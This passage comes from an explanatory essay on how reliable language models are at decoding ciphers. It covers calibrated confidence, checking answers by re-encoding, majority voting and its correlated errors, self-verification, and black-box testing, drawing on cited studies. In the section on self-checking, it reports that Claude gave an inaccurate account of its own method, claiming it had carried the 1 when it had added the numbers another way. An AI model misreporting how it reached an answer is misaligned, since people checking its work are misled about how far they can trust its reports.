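The result shows that steps that are only usually right can produce a very long correct answer. It is weaker evidence about what the network itself can do, since the researchers supplied the strategy and an ordinary program tracked the position, counted the votes and ran the loop. The method also needs a task that can be divided into steps, and the network's most likely answer at each step must be the right one. A shift cipher is easy to divide, because a program could ask for one letter at a time. That might even reduce the network's bias toward likely text, since it would have no word to complete, but Meyerson and colleagues did not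 test ciphers.

### Confidence as a warning

If a model's confidence dropped whenever it made an error, users could check only the low-confidence answers. Researchers measure how well confidence predicts correctness with a score called AUROC, the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

*CogBattery* (2026) reports an average score of 0.573 for 54 models, compared with 0.714 for people on the same questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 86%, but they were right 66% of the time. Their answer-token probabilities were a better guide than their stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found a score of 0.71 for a Gemma model's stated confidence, meaning that a wrong answer still gets higher confidence than a right one 29% of the time. Neither result comes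 from ciphers, and evidence on exact tasks is scarce.

The existing work on mathematics suggests looking at the steps as well as the answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that a model can assign a very high probability to its final answer after reasoning incorrectly, and that an improbable earlier token may mark where the reasoning went wrong. When a model decodes a cipher letter by letter, the corresponding signal would be the probability of each letter it writes, not of the finished word.

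Another weakness of the finished word's probability is that it already includes the preference for likely text. In the earlier example, the model would give STAY a probability of 98% even though the sender wrote STAZ. That figure could be perfectly calibrated across ordinary messages and still be useless to that sender.

### Checking the output from outside

When the key is known, a few lines of ordinary code can check a decoding. Suppose a model decodes FDW under rot-3 as CAR. The code enciphers CAR, gets FDU, and finds that the third letter doesn't match. If no two texts have the same ciphertext, this check catches every wrong letter, even when the decoded word is plausible. It works no matter how the model found its answer.

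The check has some limits:

- Some ciphers are not one-to-one. Several old ones treat I and J as the same letter, so re-encoding can't tell which of the two the sender meant.
- A correct answer can fail the check. Many Base64 decoders read both TQ== and TR== as the letter M, but encoding M gives only TQ==.
- When the key is unknown, re-encoding shows only that the text and the proposed key fit together, so ARENA and RIVER would both pass for DUHQD.

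Code that can encipher with a known shift can usually decipher too, so it is often simpler to let the code do the whole job. This avoids the network's arithmetic errors but not its copying errors. In Pai and Xian's runs with exact programs, the errors came from the model passing the programs wrong numbers, most often because it mixed up the order of the four it was carrying. Sato adds that a model may not use a tool at all for a problem that looks easy. For ciphers, it is safest if the program reads the original ciphertext from a file and sends its output directly to the user, so that the model never retypes either. A check by re-encoding also needs the original ciphertext, because a match with a miscopied one doesn't show that the decoding is correct.

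Voting needs neither a key nor a program that knows the cipher, but it removes only the errors that samples don't share. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple model in which voters sometimes all enter a state of shared failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample is wrong 5% of the time on 98% of ciphertexts. On the other 2%, a bias towards some common word makes it wrong 90% of the time, always with that word. A single sample is then wrong 6.7% of the time overall. A majority vote of nine samples is wrong 2% of the time, almost entirely on the biased ciphertexts, and adding voters won't lower that figure but will make the wrong answers look more certain.

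This may be why voting has worked unevenly. Pai and Xian also tried replacing the exact programs with a second copy of the model. Taking the majority of three samples corrected most of that copy's arithmetic errors, but not the first copy's mistakes in carrying the numbers. In Sinha and colleagues' running totals, voting helped only marginally, far less than letting the model reason.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while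 the best single model got 90.5%.

A decoded string can be wrong in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so random errors should rarely produce the same wrong string. If five models agree on "xcbrouw", they are therefore probably right. Agreement on a real word such as "mariner" is weaker evidence, because it could come from a shared bias toward that word rather than from correct decoding.

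Asking the model to check itself is the weakest of these remedies. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their earlier totals at each turn, Gemma 3 models did better at first but then ran out of context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new errors while recalculating. A model's account of its method is no better as a check, since Claude said it had carried the 1 when it had actually added the numbers another way.

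### Testing without understanding

None of these checks requires knowing what happens inside the network, and that knowledge may be unnecessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers found out how it works. Meyerson and colleagues also treated their model as a black box. They measured its error rate on a sample of moves, worked out how many votes they needed, and finished a million moves without a mistake. While 100 perfect decodings are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%, three million would lower that limit to one in a million, and a test of that size is practical for short strings.

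This argument is strong as long as the inputs in use resemble those in the test, and the model, prompt and settings stay the same. It is stronger for a shift cipher with a known key, because each answer can be checked by re-encoding it, so the average accuracy is unimportant. Once an answer has passed that check, knowing that the network subtracts the key would not make the answer more trustworthy. It also would not show how often the network makes mistakes, which only testing can measure.

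Knowing the mechanism helps with inputs that a test leaves out. Quirke and Barez knew which columns their five-digit adder could read, so they could predict its failures on long chains of nines, which a random test might barely have included. Similarly, someone who knows that a decoder relies on the text being likely knows to test it on passwords before trusting it with them.

Knowing the mechanism can also make a complete test possible. If a network decodes every letter separately, in the same way at every position, then 650 tests cover every combination of letter and shift, and therefore every string of any length. Without that knowledge, even the seven-letter strings would be far too many to test. But someone would first have to show that a letter's neighbours and position make no difference, because a model that decodes a lone Q correctly may still decode it incorrectly when the tokenizer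 joins it to the next two letters.
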